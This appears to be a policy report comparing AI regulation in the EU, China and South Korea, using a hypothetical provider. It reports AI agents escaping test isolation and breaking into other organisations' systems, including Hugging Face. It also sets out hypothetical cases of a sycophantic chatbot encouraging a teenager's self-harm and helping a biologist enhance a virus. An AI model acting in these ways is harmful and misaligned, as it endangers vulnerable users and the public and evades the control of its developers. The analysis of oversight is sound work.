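| South Korea, transparency | It generates replies with AI | Aldwick must tell users and label output |
| South Korea, high-performance AI | About a tenth of the compute threshold | No duties |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Companionship is not a listed use | Probably no duties |
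| South Korea, local representative | At most 150,000 daily users | Depends on revenue |

Lawyers disagree about whether China's AI companion rules cover providers abroad. Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), thinks they probably don't, because unlike the 2023 Measures, they don't mention foreign providers. Han Kun (2025), a Chinese law firm, thought the draft's wording could include services offered from outside the country. The answer may matter little in practice, because the 2023 Measures let the CAC have other agencies use "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks Chinese law, which could mean blocking it.

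In South Korea, whether Aldwick needs a representative depends on its revenue. If a tenth of its Korean users pay $8 a month, they bring in $1.44 million a year, well below the threshold for AI revenue. But Cooley's summary mentions South Korea only for the user count, so revenue worldwide may count. If it does, and 100,000 people worldwide pay the same price, Aldwick earns $9.6 million a year and needs a representative. Its income from selling model access to other firms would probably count too.

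The two laws differ most when a 15-year-old girl wants an AI boyfriend. If China's companion rules apply, Aldwick may not provide one. South Korea's AI Basic Act allows Aldwick to provide one if she knows it is software.

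## What must a company do when its product is both a model and a large service?

A companion chatbot in China can come under two sets of rules at once. OpenAI is in a similar position in the EU. The AI Act already regulates its general-purpose models, and from January 2027 ChatGPT will also have the extra duties that the Digital Services Act places on very large search engines.

Suppose the Commission also designates Aldwick's chatbot, which 49 million people in the EU use to search the web. The chatbot runs on Aldwick's larger model, which is above the AI Act's training-compute threshold.

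### Duties for the service

Aldwick must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year. The European Commission lists the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Aldwick must then take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it finds, but it can largely choose which measures to take. For example, if its chatbot gives voters the wrong polling dates, Aldwick could restrict it to dates from official websites.

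Aldwick must have an independent auditor check this work every year. If the result is not fully positive, Aldwick has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. This is a stronger check than Australia's industry code, under which companies rate their own risks, although Aldwick still chooses and pays the auditor.

Researchers vetted by a regulator can also request internal data from the service to study systemic risks. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers can get only data that is publicly accessible on the service, which may be very little for a chatbot because most conversations are private.

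If Aldwick shows advertisements, it must publish a searchable archive of them, including who paid for each one and whom it targeted. Aldwick also pays the Commission a yearly fee to cover the work of supervising it. The Digital Services Act caps the fee at 0.05% of worldwide net income, so a company that makes €1 billion in profit pays at most €500,000, and one with a loss may pay nothing.

Breaking these rules can cost Aldwick up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover.

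### Duties for the model

Like every provider of a general-purpose model, Aldwick must document how it trained and tested its model, and Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* notes that it must keep this documentation up to date. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It also needs a policy for obeying EU copyright law, which lets a newspaper, for instance, opt its articles out of AI training. Aldwick must also publish a summary of its training data, so that the newspaper has some chance of finding out whether its articles were used.

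Because Aldwick's model is in the systemic-risk class, it has four more duties:

- evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible fixes
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

These risks mostly differ from those on the first list. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and disasters involving nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological materials.

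The maximum fine under the model rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). If Aldwick's turnover is €20 billion, it could pay up to €600 million under those rules and €1.2 billion (6%) under the Digital Services Act. For a company with turnover below €250 million, the model rules have the higher maximum. At €100 million, the limits are €15 million under the model rules and €6 million under the Digital Services Act.

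### A voluntary code for binding duties

Ireland's Online Safety Code binds every video platform it covers, but companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. The code explains in detail how a provider can meet duties that the AI Act states in a few lines.

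Companies that sign and follow the Code will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to a Commission statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Those that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, and the Code is still a benchmark for them. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed or to comply with the Code's three chapters in another way.

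Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company is complying. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text of the AI Omnibus, states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Aldwick can rely on the Code as evidence, but the Commission can still find its evaluations inadequate. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a type of secondary legislation.

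### The two laws side by side

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act's rules for models |
|---|---|---|
| What the law regulates | Aldwick's search service and perhaps related systems | Aldwick's model, including in other firms' products |
| What triggers the strictest duties | 45 million monthly EU users and a Commission decision | More than 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or a Commission decision |
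| Meaning of "systemic risk" | Broad social harm from a very large service | Large-scale harm from the most capable models |
| Supervisor | The Commission, with national regulators | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| When duties start | Four months after the Commission notifies Aldwick of its designation | Notification within two weeks of meeting the threshold, which can be before release |
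| Regular outside check | Yearly audit | None, but the AI Office can test the model |
| What the regulator can demand | Data, explanations of algorithms, inspections | Documents, and access to the model itself |
| What the regulator can stop | The service, temporarily and through a national court, as a last resort | Sale of the model in the EU |
| Maximum fine | 6% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

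The model duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can examine a model much more closely than an ordinary auditor could. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and every level of access that Aldwick's own employees have. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests. It can also make Aldwick switch off any logging that would record the experts' work, because Aldwick could otherwise see the test questions and train the model to pass.

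If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only initial evidence of a breach. Fining Aldwick takes longer, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

Suspending a service is much harder under the Digital Services Act. The Commission must first exhaust its other powers, and a national court must approve the suspension. Lawmakers had reason to be more cautious there, since closing a social network silences its users. But withdrawing an AI model could also be very disruptive if thousands of companies had built products on it.

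### A chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm

Suppose a 15-year-old tells Aldwick's chatbot every night for a month that she wants to hurt herself. The chatbot tends to agree with its users, and eventually tells her she is right and suggests how to do it.

Aldwick should find this kind of danger in its yearly risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, which has to cover minors and mental well-being. Aldwick could respond by training the model to disagree more, directing users in crisis to a helpline, or giving teenagers a more cautious version. The auditor would check whether these measures worked, and researchers could ask for data on how the chatbot treats minors. One terrible conversation would not automatically put Aldwick in breach, because its duty is to take adequate measures for the service as a whole.

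The main doubt is whether that duty covers her conversations at all, since the chatbot may never search the web during them.

The model rules have no such gap, because they apply to the model in every conversation, including those in other companies' apps. But they suit this harm less well, because the AI Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and a model can encourage self-harm without them. The Commission could argue that this is harmful manipulation, one of the risks on its list. Aldwick would reply that the chatbot merely agreed with her.

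Incident reporting would be more useful. Under the AI Act, a death or serious harm to someone's health is a serious incident even if an AI system caused it only indirectly. If the girl was badly injured, Aldwick would probably have to tell the AI Office, and it would also have reason to check for the same problem in the therapy app that another company built on its model.

A separate part of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The AI Office would enforce this ban against Aldwick, which made both the chatbot and the model. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, which is higher than under either set of rules in the table. But the AI Office would have to show that the chatbot exploited the girl's age and distorted her behaviour, which is harder than showing that it gave her dangerous answers.

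The Digital Services Act is therefore the better law for this case, provided it covers plain chat. If it doesn't, the ban could deal with the worst products, but Aldwick would have no clear duty to look for the problem in advance.

Her parents' options also depend on which rule they think Aldwick broke. They could report a breach of the ban through the AI Office's public complaints tool, but according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), they could not use it to complain that Aldwick had failed to evaluate its model. The AI Office's separate channel for complaints about model duties is for companies that build on a model, such as the toymaker. Aldwick's own staff can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool.

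### The chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon

Suppose a trained biologist asks the chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily. Over several weeks, the chatbot helps him solve the problems he runs into in his laboratory.

The Digital Services Act lists public security as a risk, so Aldwick would have to cover this danger in its yearly assessment. But most of the law's tools suit harms that affect many users a little. An advertising archive would not help find the biologist, and a researcher studying a sample of conversations would be unlikely to come across his conversations.

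The biologist could easily avoid the designated service as well. He could buy access to the model through Aldwick's API, or use an app built on it with only 5,000 users. If thieves stole the model's weights, he could run the model without filters on rented computers, and no service would be involved.

The model rules cover each of these routes. Aldwick must test whether the model gives a would-be attacker dangerous help, for example by having biologists attempt harmless versions of an attacker's tasks with and without it. If it does, Aldwick must reduce the risk from access through its API as well as its chatbot. Its cybersecurity duty also matters, because safeguards are little use if someone can steal the model and remove them.

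All of this would apply even if the chatbot had no users yet. The AI Office could test the model and could keep it off the EU market if Aldwick had broken the rules and the danger was serious. The Digital Services Act requires a designated company to assess major new features before launch, but it gives no regulator a comparable power over the model.

### AI inside a designated service

The EU has tried to stop companies from doing the same work twice. The Digital Services Act's risk rules already cover models built into designated services. Recital 118 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) therefore presumes that the AI Act's "corresponding obligations" are fulfilled for these models, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

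That could help Aldwick with the self-harm case, because one good assessment of how the chatbot treats teenagers might satisfy both laws. The same argument would be weak for biological weapons, even though the Digital Services Act covers public security. No duty in that law corresponds to protecting a model's weights from theft, and the presumption applies only to the extent that the model is part of the designated service, which leaves out API sales. A recital also cannot cancel a duty in the AI Act's main text.

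Another weakness of the recital is that it gives companies less reason to look for risks that the other law misses, because they can rely on the presumption until someone identifies one.

The Omnibus, which lawmakers adopted in July 2026, changes who supervises AI systems. The AI Office was already responsible for systems whose provider had also made the underlying model. It now also supervises systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider, and any AI system that is part of a designated platform or search engine. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2026 as the date these powers took effect.

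Suppose a designated social network builds its own assistant on Aldwick's model. The AI Office now checks whether the assistant complies with the AI Act, which was previously a national authority's job. The small company behind the therapy app still answers to a national authority. If that authority suspected a breach by the social network, it could ask the AI Office to act, and the Office would have to reply within four months.

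For AI in designated services, the Omnibus makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry", so the Commission should start with these before it asks for a new assessment under the AI Act. The AI Office can still investigate a breach afterwards. It can inspect offices in the EU, order a company to give it access to an AI system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. It can also make a company's promises legally binding. It must publish its decision when it makes promises binding or finds a breach.

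Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned companies from offering AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if such results are foreseeable and reproducible and the generator lacks reasonable safeguards. When the Commission opened its investigation into Grok's images in January, it had to use the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). If the same thing happened on X now, the AI Office could also act against Grok itself.

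### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained 38 more staff for its new work, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. Mondaq reports that the other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with it.

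The Commission then made a more serious threat when a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Journalists had asked him about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers during tests at OpenAI. Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents.

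OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies.

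The companies could argue that the AI Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official answered that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

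The exemption's wording partly supports each side. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which helps the Commission because an agent loose on the internet is certainly operating in the real world. But the companies had meant to test their agents in isolation, and a model that escapes has not been offered to any customer. The Commission's case would be easier to make for a model already on sale in the EU, whose provider plainly has a duty to manage its risks, than for an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face breach. If a court sided with the companies, the strictest rules for models would not cover some of the most dangerous moments in their development.

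OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, so the Commission can also check whether they have kept their commitments on reducing risks and reporting incidents.

No fine or recall under the model rules appears to have become public by early December. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected more orders to fix problems than large fines in the first year. He thought having to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine. The Commission cannot yet penalise OpenAI for failing to meet ChatGPT's extra duties under the Digital Services Act, because those duties have not started.

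### Does OpenAI have to do the same work twice?

According to an article on Mondaq, the Digital Services Act adds a parallel set of duties that "do not map neatly" onto those in the AI Act and may sometimes conflict with them. Aldwick would have to assess the risks of largely the same technology twice, using two definitions of systemic risk. If it retrained the model to agree with users less often, it might have to explain the change to two teams of European Commission officials.

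The two laws mostly cover different harms, as their defenders can point out, so removing either set of duties would leave a gap. A company could do everything the Digital Services Act requires and still protect its model's weights badly. It could also test the model thoroughly for weapons risks without ever examining how the chatbot affects lonely teenagers.

The laws overlap more on some risks. Both list fundamental rights, and both could cover a chatbot that manipulates voters. Aldwick could reasonably expect officials to accept one set of tests for such risks. Under the Omnibus, the authorities must coordinate, must not punish a company twice for the same offence, and must take earlier fines for the same conduct into account.

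One of the Omnibus's safeguards could make the repetition worse. Officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Suppose Aldwick's yearly audit shows that the model's refusals fail in long conversations. If Aldwick doesn't consent, the AI Office may have to request the same evidence again under the AI Act. The rule protects companies that supply information for one purpose from having officials use it for another. But a company that refused consent would have a much weaker case for complaining about duplicate requests.
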